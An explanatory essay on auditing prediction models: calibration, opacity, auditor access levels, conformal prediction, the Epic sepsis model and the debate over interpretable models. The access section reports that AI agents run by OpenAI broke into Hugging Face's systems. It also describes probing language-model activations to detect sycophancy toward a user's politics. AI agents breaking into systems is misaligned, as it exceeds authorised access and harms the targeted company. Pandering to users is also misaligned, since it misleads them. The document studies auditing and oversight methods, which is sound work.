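# What can be learned about a prediction model without opening it

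## Prediction models, their assumptions and the kinds of access an auditor can have

A learned prediction model is a rule, fitted to past examples, that maps inputs to a forecast, a score or a piece of text. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients will fall ill again, lenders to estimate who will repay, and courts to estimate who will reoffend. Large language models, which power chatbots, predict the next word or fragment of a word. Outsiders usually cannot read a model's rule, and even the builders of the largest models cannot follow it. An audit is a structured check of specific claims about a model, usually by someone other than the model owner. The model owner is the person or organisation that built or runs the model and controls access to it. What an audit can establish depends on the claim being checked and on how much the owner lets the auditor see.

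### How developers fit a model

Developers start from a table of past cases. Each row holds the inputs, which are facts available at the time of the prediction, and the target, the recorded quantity the model has to predict. A hospital that wants to know which patients will soon come back might use age and earlier stays as inputs, and whether the patient returned within 30 days as the target. The developers choose the general form of a prediction rule, with adjustable numbers called weights. A fitting procedure then changes the weights to bring the outputs as close as possible to the recorded targets in one part of the table, the training set. The developers hold back the other part as a test set, because a flexible rule can match its training cases by fitting chance patterns in them.

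The test set gives a fairer but still limited picture. Developers typically split the table at random, as Lipton (2016) observes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, so the test cases come from the same source as the training cases. Next year's patients, or patients in another town, may differ from both. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and the cases it is used on. The absence of such a shift is one of the assumptions behind any prediction. These assumptions are conditions on the data, the target or the use that must hold for the output to mean what its users think it means.

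Many models with a yes-or-no target do their arithmetic in log-odds. If p is a probability, its log-odds are ln(p/(1−p)): zero when p is one half, negative when the event is less likely than not. Adding up effects on the probability scale can push the total past 0 or 1, whereas log-odds can take any value, so a model can add its inputs' contributions there and convert the sum x back at the end with p = 1/(1+e^(−x)). Logistic regression is the standard model of this kind. A small invented example, for a hospital that wants to predict readmission, has two inputs:

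log-odds = −2 + 0.8A + 0.6B + 0.9AB

Here A is 1 if the patient had a prior admission and B is 1 if the patient lives alone; otherwise each is 0. The model's inputs therefore distinguish only four kinds of patient.

| Prior admission (A) | Lives alone (B) | Log-odds | Probability of readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| 1 | 0 | −1.2 | 23.1% |
| 0 | 1 | −1.4 | 19.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 57.4% |

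The last term in the formula, an interaction, counts only when both conditions hold. Without it, the bottom row would be −0.6, or 35.4%. Real readmission models have much the same form, with more terms. *Prediction tool for discharge disposition and 30-day readmission using electronic health records* presents one for patients with traumatic brain injury. It is a logistic regression with a starting value of −3.310 and seven predictors, including prior inpatient stays. Living alone is also a realistic input. *Living Alone and Homelessness as Predictors of 30-Day Potentially Preventable Hospital Readmission* (LaWall, Wu and colleagues, 2019) took it from the electronic records of 21,274 hospitalizations in Hawai‘i, 16.5% of which were of people living alone.

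### Two ways for a prediction to be good

A model can rank cases well, and it can assign them accurate probabilities. AUROC measures ranking, as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (here, a patient who returned) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the invented model is well calibrated, about 12 in 100 of the patients it gives a probability of 11.9% should return.

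Good discrimination and good calibration do not guarantee each other. If someone subtracted 1 from every log-odds in the table, the four probabilities would fall to 4.7%, 10.0%, 8.3% and 33.2%. The patients would stay in the same order, so the AUROC would not change, but at least one of the two sets of probabilities would have to be wrong. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that were tested on 2 million British patients and had almost the same AUROC, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011, which was better calibrated.

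Calibration also comes in degrees. The weakest version requires only that the average prediction match the overall rate of events, so a model can pass with errors that cancel out. The strongest requires agreement at every combination of inputs, which Van Calster and colleagues call utopian for ordinary clinical models. Checking this for the invented model would take four comparisons. Studies often skip even the weaker checks. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, reports that calibration is the performance measure most commonly left out of studies of machine-learning prediction models.

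*Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models* (Carroll, Hall and colleagues, 2025) shows how far both measures can fall. It tested three readmission models from a single children's hospital. On the 2016–2018 records used to fit them, their AUROCs were 0.76, 0.84 and 0.79. On the same hospital's 2019 patients, they were 0.65, 0.73 and 0.67, and at 47 other hospitals the medians were 0.64, 0.73 and 0.65. Most of the drop in ranking performance therefore appeared with new patients at the original hospital, and on average the models ranked patients almost as well at the other hospitals. Carroll and colleagues suggest that changes in circulating infections and overly coarse predictors contributed to the drop, and some of it may have arisen because models usually score higher on the data used to fit them. Calibration held up less well than ranking, with one model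 adequately calibrated at 3 of the 47 other hospitals and the other two at 9 each.

### Why a model can be opaque

Those readmission models are small enough to read. Many other models cannot be read, or can be read only by some people, and Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three reasons. A company or state may deliberately withhold the rule, the reader may lack technical training, or the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they run may make the model hard to understand.

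The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a vendor sold the invented readmission model but kept its four numbers private, publishing them would end the secrecy. A patient unfamiliar with log-odds would still need an explanation or an expert to understand the formula. Publication and expertise would not be enough to make a language model with billions of weights understandable, because even a specialist who has all the weights cannot trace by hand how they combine to produce a sentence. A model can be opaque for more than one of these reasons. According to Lipton, the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a motive. However, a loan applicant who does not have the weights gains little from the model's simple form.

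Transparency is just as mixed a notion, and Lipton finds three senses of it in the literature. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but nobody has a comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps all three terms but describes the last as an open mathematical path from input to output, which concerns the finished model rather than its training.

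The invented model easily passes the simulation test, since a person can work out its predictions with a pocket calculator. Decomposing it takes more care, because the weight of 0.6 on living alone is the whole effect only for patients without a prior admission; for the others the effect is 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. Weights also depend on which other inputs the developers included. In a Swiss cohort of patients with chronic conditions, *Social disparities in unplanned 30-day readmission rates after hospital discharge* found a significant effect of living alone that disappeared once the statistical model included the length of the hospital stay. Both versions were legible, but someone reading that single weight as a fact about patients who live alone would have drawn opposite conclusions from them. Lipton warns that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to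 understand than a compact neural network.

An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can read and follow. The alternative is a post hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's outputs that a separate method produces after training. One common method fits a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the outputs of the first. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, and a surrogate can look sensible without being faithful. For example, a surrogate that gave a fixed number of points for a prior admission and a fixed number for living alone, with no interaction, could not reproduce all four log-odds in the table above.

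### Four kinds of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe four kinds of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, the auditor can only choose inputs and see outputs. For example, the auditor can enter two imaginary patients, both with a prior admission but only one living alone, and see the estimate rise from 23.1% to 57.4%.

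Grey-box access adds some internal quantities. Suppose the hospital's software displays only "high risk" above 50% and "low risk" below it. Three of the four kinds of patient produce the same display, and an auditor needs the underlying score to tell 11.9% from 23.1%. In language models, the corresponding quantity is the probability of each possible next word. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator who sees those probabilities can estimate performance directly from them, without sampling many answers and counting. Grey-box access covers a wide range, which Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) turn into a graded scale in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* The scale runs from the bare prediction to the raw score and then through the network's hidden layers one at a time,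 starting nearest the output.

White-box access lets an auditor retrain the model and read its weights, its activations (the numbers that a network's internal units produce for a given input) and its gradients, which show how the output would respond to small changes. For the readmission model, the auditor can read the formula itself, including the interaction. Casper and colleagues illustrate the benefit for language models with sycophancy, the tendency to pander to a user's views. By querying, an auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. Access to the activations also lets the auditor train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If no classifier can recover the user's apparent politics from the activations, the model is unlikely to be adapting its answers to them, although a single probe may fail only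 because it is weak.

Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documents and internal test results. It can answer questions that no level of access to the model itself can. In the children's hospital models, for instance, "readmission" meant a return to the same hospital, and planned returns counted. An auditor can find that definition in the documentation, but not by querying the model or inspecting its weights. Casper and colleagues also report that audits of training data have found hateful content and child-abuse material in widely used datasets.

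*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that grey-box access includes black-box access, and white-box access includes both, whereas outside-the-box access is separate from all three. An auditor can therefore have documents about a model without access to the model itself, or the reverse. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed beforehand, and they could not query the main model involved.

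Authors define these kinds of access differently, so the label on an audit needs checking against what the auditor actually had. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes training data in white-box access and uses "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions but not to the weights. Casper and colleagues classify retraining a model on the auditor's own data as white-box, Charnock and colleagues classify it as grey-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* classifies it as outside-the-box.

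In practice, an auditor's access depends on their institutional position. Internal teams may see everything, while outside researchers often work through black-box queries, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes. Models with published weights are the exception. Developers of the most capable commercial models decide whether to grant deeper access. Owners have legitimate reasons to limit it. Goyal and colleagues list trade secrets and personal information, and add that even query access has allowed outsiders to extract training data and to copy a model's abilities into another model.

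### Three questions about one model

An auditor can ask what a model computes, whether its predictions are right, and whether it predicts the right thing. Each question needs different evidence. The table of four outputs shows everything the readmission model computes. But to check whether 57 in 100 patients with a prior admission who live alone do come back, somebody has to follow such patients and count. As Lipton notes, most standard performance measures need only predictions and recorded outcomes, so an auditor can check predictions well even when nobody can read the rule. Conversely, the children's hospital models were readable but mostly miscalibrated elsewhere.

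An accurate model may still not serve its purpose. If the target is readmission to the same hospital, a patient who leaves one hospital and enters another a week later counts as a success, so a model could predict the target perfectly and still be of no use to the patient. Using a correct prediction can also make it wrong. Lipton recounts the case of a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. These patients did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed less care, it would have removed the treatment on which the prediction depended.

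There are five positions on what an auditor should examine. The first is that a model should be trusted if its predictions have matched outcomes on the cases that matter, whether or not anybody can read it. Advocates of interpretable models reply that serious decisions should rest only on rules that people can follow from input to output. Others accept closed models and think careful querying can produce explanations good enough for people to check and contest the models' decisions. Supporters of white-box audits think that any practical number of queries will miss some faults, and that auditors should examine weights and activations. The fifth position is that auditors should look first at the data, the target and the intended use, because a model can compute exactly what its developers intended and still be wrong for the job.

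## The case for judging a model by its results

The statistician Leo Breiman worked as a consultant for thirteen years before joining the Berkeley faculty in 1980. His clients wanted predictions, such as the next day's ozone level over Los Angeles, and he judged his models by how well they predicted cases that had not been used to fit them. When he began reading academic journals again, he found that almost every article started by assuming that a particular equation had produced the data. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) describes these two approaches as separate cultures. Data modellers choose an equation, estimate its weights and draw conclusions about the world from them. Algorithmic modellers treat the process behind the data as unknown and look for any rule that predicts new cases well. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians were data modellers and thought their approach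 had led the field astray.

Part of his case was that a readable equation may misdescribe the world, and that the usual checks often fail to reveal this. In a simulation with seven inputs, he controlled how far the true relationship departed from a straight line, and standard tests rejected the straight-line model only when the departure was extreme. Different equations can also fit the same data about equally well. With 30 candidate inputs, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and usually many of the resulting regressions have errors within 1% of the lowest while relying on different inputs. Someone who reads one of them as an account of which inputs matter is overlooking others that fit about as well.

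Breiman's remaining argument was about accuracy. He compared single decision trees, which are easy to read, with random forests, in which many trees vote on the answer. The forest was wrong in 3.4% of test cases on a letter-recognition task, and the single tree in 12.4%. The difference was smaller on a set of diabetes records, where the error rates were 24.2% and 25.3%. He graded single trees A+ for interpretability and forests F.

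Breiman still wanted to understand the data. He advised aiming for accuracy first and asking why afterwards, because conclusions drawn from an inaccurate model are unreliable. On the records of 155 hepatitis patients, a logistic regression had an error rate of 17.4%, compared with 20.6% for predicting that everybody would survive. Breiman saw little reason to trust such a regression to identify the important inputs. A random forest reduced the error rate to 12.3% and identified different inputs as important. Advocates of interpretable models dispute his general claim that accuracy requires complexity.

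### Evidence and explanation in medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still use lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is uncertain. But plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed the disease and died at higher rates than the control group.

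People who favor judging a model by its results argue that when causal knowledge is incomplete, a well-tested finding deserves more confidence than the theory meant to explain it. They add that if a hospital rejects the more accurate of two diagnostic models because nobody can understand how it works, the hospital will miss diseases it could have caught.

The comparison with drugs also limits how far this position extends. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and the evidence for a model likewise covers only the task it was tested on. On this view, a hospital that relied on the pneumonia model to decide which asthma patients needed less care would have been using it for an untested task.

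The parallel with drug trials is not exact, because a randomised drug trial measures what happens when patients take the drug, while a test on past records measures only whether a model's predictions matched outcomes. To find out whether patients do better when doctors see the model's score, a hospital needs to run a trial in which doctors use it.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to give doctors dependable reassurance about a decision for an individual patient. They recommend rigorous validation, both at the hospital where a model was built and elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve the safety and trust that people hope to get from explanations. They also caution against requiring explainability for clinical use.

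The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that there is a distinct "black box problem" to solve. Pedeferri (2021) summarises her 2020 paper, *Against Interpretability*, under the same title. She finds the word "interpretable" poorly defined, since it may refer to a prediction, the mechanism behind it or the reasons that would justify it. Describing the mechanism need not justify the prediction. Someone who asks a colleague to justify an answer does not want to hear how the colleague's neurons fired, and a trace of activity through a neural network does not provide a justification either. Krishnan also treats interpretability as a means to ends such as fairness and reliability, which people may be able to reach in other ways. She does not say that the concept should be abandoned.

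### Reliability as a ground for belief

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, offer a theory of knowledge that fits judging a model by its results. They write about computer simulations, which run through more steps than any person could check. If justifying a belief required checking every step behind it, nobody could justifiably believe a simulation's results. They instead adopt a form of reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, that a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, while a lucky cup from an unreliable machine does not.

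Someone still has to show that the process is reliable, and Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for this. Researchers can check the code against the mathematics and the results against measurements. They can also see whether differently built models agree, look at the past successes and failures of the methods used, and draw on expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak by itself. Checking the code requires access to it, so even this defence of opaque processes relies partly on more than querying the model.

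Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and denies that high accuracy is sufficient. His example is a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. The network reached an AUROC of 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently picked up some real difference between the two original sets of photographs. Durán still calls the system unreliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances that facial measurements leave out. People who judge models by results can accept that verdict, because success in sorting one collection of photographs is not evidence that the network could pick out criminals among strangers.

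### What a test has to cover

How much a good result proves depends on which cases the testers held back. Breiman chose these cases differently in two projects. To predict whether a chemical contained chlorine, he randomly set aside 5,000 of 30,000 compounds for testing. His decision tree correctly classified 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without. To forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles, he fitted a model to the first five years of weather records and tested it on the last two. That split resembles actual use, because a forecast always concerns a later day. The model gave too many false alarms, and Breiman considered the project a failure.

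Even testing a model on later data from the same hospital reveals little about how it would perform at another. A second hospital may have different patients, order different tests and record the same illness differently. No test at the original hospital could have shown how poorly calibrated the children's hospital models would be elsewhere.

Averages can also hide a group for which the model works badly. A model that is wrong for 10% of 10,000 patients could be wrong for 8% of the 9,000 in the majority (720 errors) and 28% of the 1,000 in a minority (280 errors). Testers therefore have to count errors separately for each group. They also have to count missed cases separately from false alarms, because the two do different kinds of harm. Error rates measured on small groups are imprecise, and the number of cases needed rises quickly as the error being measured becomes rarer.

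Rare errors can also be serious. A face-matching system used by the police might be right almost every time and still lead to an innocent person being imprisoned. Durán credits the philosopher Paul Humphreys with this objection to reliabilism, under the name "statistically insignificant but serious errors". An error rate counts every mistake equally unless someone gives different kinds of mistake different weights.

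Monitoring continues the test while the model is in use, as patients and medical practice change. A hospital has to wait 30 days to learn whether a readmission prediction was right, and a lender may wait years for a loan to be repaid. In the meantime, they can watch for changes in the inputs or in the share of cases flagged. Using the model can also distort the comparison between predictions and outcomes. If nurses see a high score, arrange extra care and prevent the readmission, the high score will look like a false alarm. A hospital can avoid this problem by comparing patients whose nurses see the score with similar patients whose nurses do not, ideally choosing at random which patients' nurses see it.

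### A coverage guarantee for a closed model

An error rate describes a batch of predictions. Split conformal prediction, which developed from work by the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, gives each new prediction a range or set of possible answers and guarantees how often these will contain the true answer. It uses only the model's outputs and some cases with known outcomes.

The auditor takes n past cases that the developers did not use for fitting, called the calibration set, and gives each a score for how far the model missed. If the model predicts length of stay, the score can be the absolute error |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the predicted number of days and y the true number. For a tolerated error rate α, the threshold q is the k-th smallest score, with

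k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number

With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error target, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 2.5 days, the range for a patient with a predicted stay of 6 days is 3.5 to 8.5 days. In general, the set for a new case contains every possible outcome with a score of at most q.

A counting argument proves the guarantee. The new patient's score, which is not yet known, and the 99 calibration scores make 100 scores in total. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, which means that their joint probability is the same in any order, and no two scores are equal, then the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It is no greater than q exactly when it is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90/100, so the range contains the true value with a probability of 90%. With ties, or with a k that had to be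 rounded up, the probability is at least 1 − α. The proof does not depend on how the model works, so a poor model gets the same guarantee as a good one, though usually with much wider ranges.

The exchangeability assumption fails if the auditor calibrates on summer patients and the hospital uses the ranges in a winter with different infections, or if the model moves to a hospital with sicker patients. The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets the auditor might have drawn. Coverage in later use varies from one set of 99 calibration cases to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

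Even when the assumption holds, average coverage does not guarantee the same coverage for any one person or subgroup. For example, the invented readmission model has a yes-or-no target, so the score can be 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, and a prediction set can contain one answer or both. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated and the 90th smallest score is 0.769. A set then includes any outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 23.1%. The results for 1,000 future patients in an assumed mix are as follows.

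| Prior admission | Lives alone | Patients | Probability of readmission | Prediction set | Share of sets containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 500 | 11.9% | No return | 88.1% |
| Yes | No | 200 | 23.1% | Return or no return | 100% |
| No | Yes | 150 | 19.8% | No return | 80.2% |
| Yes | Yes | 150 | 57.4% | Return or no return | 100% |

Overall, 91% of the sets contain the outcome, which meets the target. The figure is 80% for patients without a prior admission who live alone. It is zero for patients without a prior admission who return, because their sets never include a return. For the patients with 100% coverage, the sets give a nurse no information.

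An auditor can fix this for groups named in advance by computing a separate threshold from each group's own cases. With a 10% error target, each group needs at least nine cases, and many more for stable coverage. This approach cannot be extended to every individual. When inputs vary continuously, a method can guarantee coverage for each combination of input values only if it makes further assumptions about the data or produces prediction sets too wide to be useful.

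### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, built a model into its product to warn staff of patients at risk. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, which Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in 2021, became the best-known independent test of the model. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

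The Michigan team compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold the team examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. Of the flagged stays, 843, or about 12%, involved sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Only 183 of the 843 cases it caught involved a patient to whom doctors had not given antibiotics in good time.

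Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in external validations. Researchers kept testing the model in new settings, including two county emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024).

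Epic has since replaced the model. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version was a regression with the same fixed weights everywhere. The second, released in November 2022, is an ensemble of decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. It is trained on the local hospital's records and uses a newer definition of sepsis as its target. The new model is much harder to read than the old one, which people could have read if Epic had published the weights.

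*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four large American health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These results can't be compared directly with the Michigan figure because the hospitals and definitions differ, but they show that the model ranks patients respectably. The study also found wide variation between institutions, many alerts and a low positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct). It recommends that each hospital validate the model locally.

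A model can rank patients well and still produce mostly false alarms because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose sepsis develops in 50 of 1,000 stays, and a model flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Staff get 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so fewer than a third of the alerts are correct. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) therefore calls for sensitivity and positive predictive value at the thresholds hospitals use, in addition to the AUROC.

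The unit of evaluation also matters. A sepsis model issues new scores throughout a stay, and many studies keep only the highest one for each patient. A patient then counts as detected even if the only high score came too late to help. The second version's inputs include medicines given and procedures performed, so some scores may rise because staff already suspect sepsis and have begun to act. To test whether the model gives useful warning, a study has to count only the scores from before that point.

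The episode supports judging a model by its results but also shows the limits of doing so. Outsiders found the first version's failures using only its scores and the patients' records, and an apparently less readable successor ranks patients well. But the Michigan results came after the model was already in wide use, and they did not by themselves show why it did badly there or whether it would do better in the next hospital.

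### The charge of a double standard

Demands for explainable models have become common in law and policy. Babic and Cohen (2024) describe an increasingly vocal push by policymakers, and note that many scholars read a "right to explanation" into the European Union's data protection regulation. In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues asked whether such demands apply a double standard. People accept a judge's sentence without inspecting the judge's brain. People can usually give reasons for their decisions, but psychologists have often found that these reasons are not what moved them. Zerilli and colleagues argued that if society accepts such reasons from people, it should not require a more complete account of a machine's decisions.

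Zerilli later observes, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, that methods for explaining deep networks put being understandable ahead of being complete, and sometimes ahead of describing how the network actually computes its answer. Human explanations are much the same. In one respect a model is easier to hold to account than a person, because an auditor can run it on thousands of past cases and count its errors, which would be impractical with a judge.

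The argument is strongest against people who want a full account of a model's mechanism. It is weaker against those who want reasons for a decision, because many institutions already require people to give reasons. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the specific reasons for the refusal, whether an employee or a model made the decision, and judges write opinions that higher courts can overturn. Machines may also warrant stricter requirements than people, because one model can repeat the same mistake in every hospital or bank that uses it, while separate doctors and loan officers make partly different mistakes.

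The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the best-developed reply on behalf of the people affected. She bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know roughly how an institution makes its decisions to act in their own interests, and they need to know what counted in their own case to object to a mistake or an unfair rule. Knowing that a model is accurate doesn't meet either need. Even if a lender's model is right 95% of the time, a rejected applicant can't tell from that figure whether it was wrong about her.

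Someone who follows Krishnan can answer that the goal is to let people contest decisions, and that explanation is only one means to it. The lender could show the applicant her file, accept new evidence and have a person decide again. These remedies would catch some errors, such as a default that belongs to somebody with the same name. They work less well when the file is correct and the applicant objects to the weight the model gave something in it, because she may never learn that it affected the decision. But the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, which links explainable AI to procedural justice, cautions that a partial view of a model can make it look simpler than it is.

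Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity in medical models matters when it hinders two purposes: making models work for new patients and helping clinicians and machines decide well together. Validation directly addresses the first. The second arises when a sepsis alert conflicts with a doctor's own judgement at the bedside. She can learn from a validated positive predictive value how often such alerts are right in her hospital, but she also needs to know whether this one rests on something she has already ruled out, which the value does not show.

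## The case for using only models that people can read

A doctor who could read a sepsis model could see what an alert was based on. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that hospitals, courts and lenders should use readable models for serious decisions, and that explaining an opaque model afterwards is a poor substitute.

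Rudin's argument starts with surrogate models, which many researchers offer as explanations. If a surrogate agreed with the original model on every possible input, nobody would need the original. A surrogate that is simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere, like the readmission surrogate without the interaction. The person who receives an explanation usually can't tell whether it is wrong in her case. Rudin considers an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time and concludes that people can't trust either one.

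A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while using different inputs. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both in the American data Rudin has studied, a surrogate that used race could reproduce many of the predictions. Someone who relied on that surrogate for an explanation would then tell a black defendant that the model flagged him because of his race, although the model did not use race.

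This reasoning is strong against a surrogate meant to describe a whole model, but weaker against a statement about a single decision, which can be exact. For example, a lender can rerun an application with $1,000 less debt and see whether the model approves it. A bad explanation also doesn't make a model's predictions unreliable, since they may have matched outcomes for years.

Rudin's case depends partly on accuracy. She calls it a myth that readable models must predict less well, at least for tables whose columns have a natural meaning. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods her team tried on a fixed data set differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and fitting the models again. Breiman's comparisons of trees and forests on fixed data sets leave out such gains. In 2018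 FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box for predicting credit default and then explain it. According to Rudin, readable models predicted just as well on that data, and her team won a prize with one.

If an equally accurate readable model is usually available, anyone who wants to use a black box should have to justify it. Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid a black box whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require sellers of black boxes to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. She accepts that some serious application might need a black box but says she has not encountered one.

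### Rule lists, scoring systems and additive models

A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that applies decides the case. Rudin's example predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. A program called CORELS found this list by minimising

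share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, but mathematical results allow CORELS to rule out most of them without checking them. It finished the Broward search in under a minute.

A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points. Rudin presents one with five items that predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. It adds a point for two or more prior arrests and another for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and subtracts one for release at 40 or later. The log-odds of arrest are the total points minus 1. A man released at 20 with two prior arrests, and no points from the other items, has a total of 2, so his log-odds are 1 and his predicted risk is 73.1%.

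Generalised additive models replace points with curves:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here β₀ is a starting value and each f is a curve that shows how much one input adds to the log-odds. Logistic regression without interactions is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of inputs, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which a reader can view as a heat map. The term 0.9AB in the readmission formula is a simple example. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes explainable boosting machines as a modern additive model from Microsoft Research. These machines build their curves from many small decision trees. Each tree uses only one input or one pair, so the trees add up to curves and heat maps that a person can inspect.

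Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted such a model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die. Its age curve is flat at about −0.27 from 18 to 50. It rises slowly until 66 and then steeply, crosses zero at about 70 and levels off at +0.35 at 86. Between 50 and 86, age alone multiplies the odds of death by about 1.9. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain a small jump in the curve at 67, through changes in activity or insurance, and that another small jump at 86 may be an artefact.

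### Asthma and pneumonia

The pneumonia records came from a mid-1990s project to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could treat at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a separate system that learned readable rules from the same kind of data had found the pattern that Lipton describes, in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of dying. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* recounts that the team asked the doctors about the rule, and that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care.

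The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but feared that the networks had learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. The networks might, for example, have rated pregnant women as low-risk because those women also received extra care. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

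Twenty years later, the additive model learned the asthma pattern again. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Researchers on the original project had not noticed these patterns, which may have the same cause as the asthma pattern. Using a readable model did not reduce accuracy here. The additive model with pair terms had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for a random forest.

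Queries could have revealed the asthma effect in the neural network. An auditor could have entered the same patient with and without asthma, compared the two predicted risks, and repeated the test on other patients in case the effect varied. The model had only 46 inputs, so the auditor could have tested each one this way and probably found the chest-pain effect too. Testing combinations is harder, because 46 inputs form 1,035 pairs. The additive model used only ten pairs, so a reader could look at all of them.

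The doctors could explain why asthma patients died less often because they knew how hospitals treat such patients. Reading or querying the model would not have shown the reason. Whether the pattern needs correcting also depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the uncorrected model suits a health insurer, which needs to predict outcomes under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

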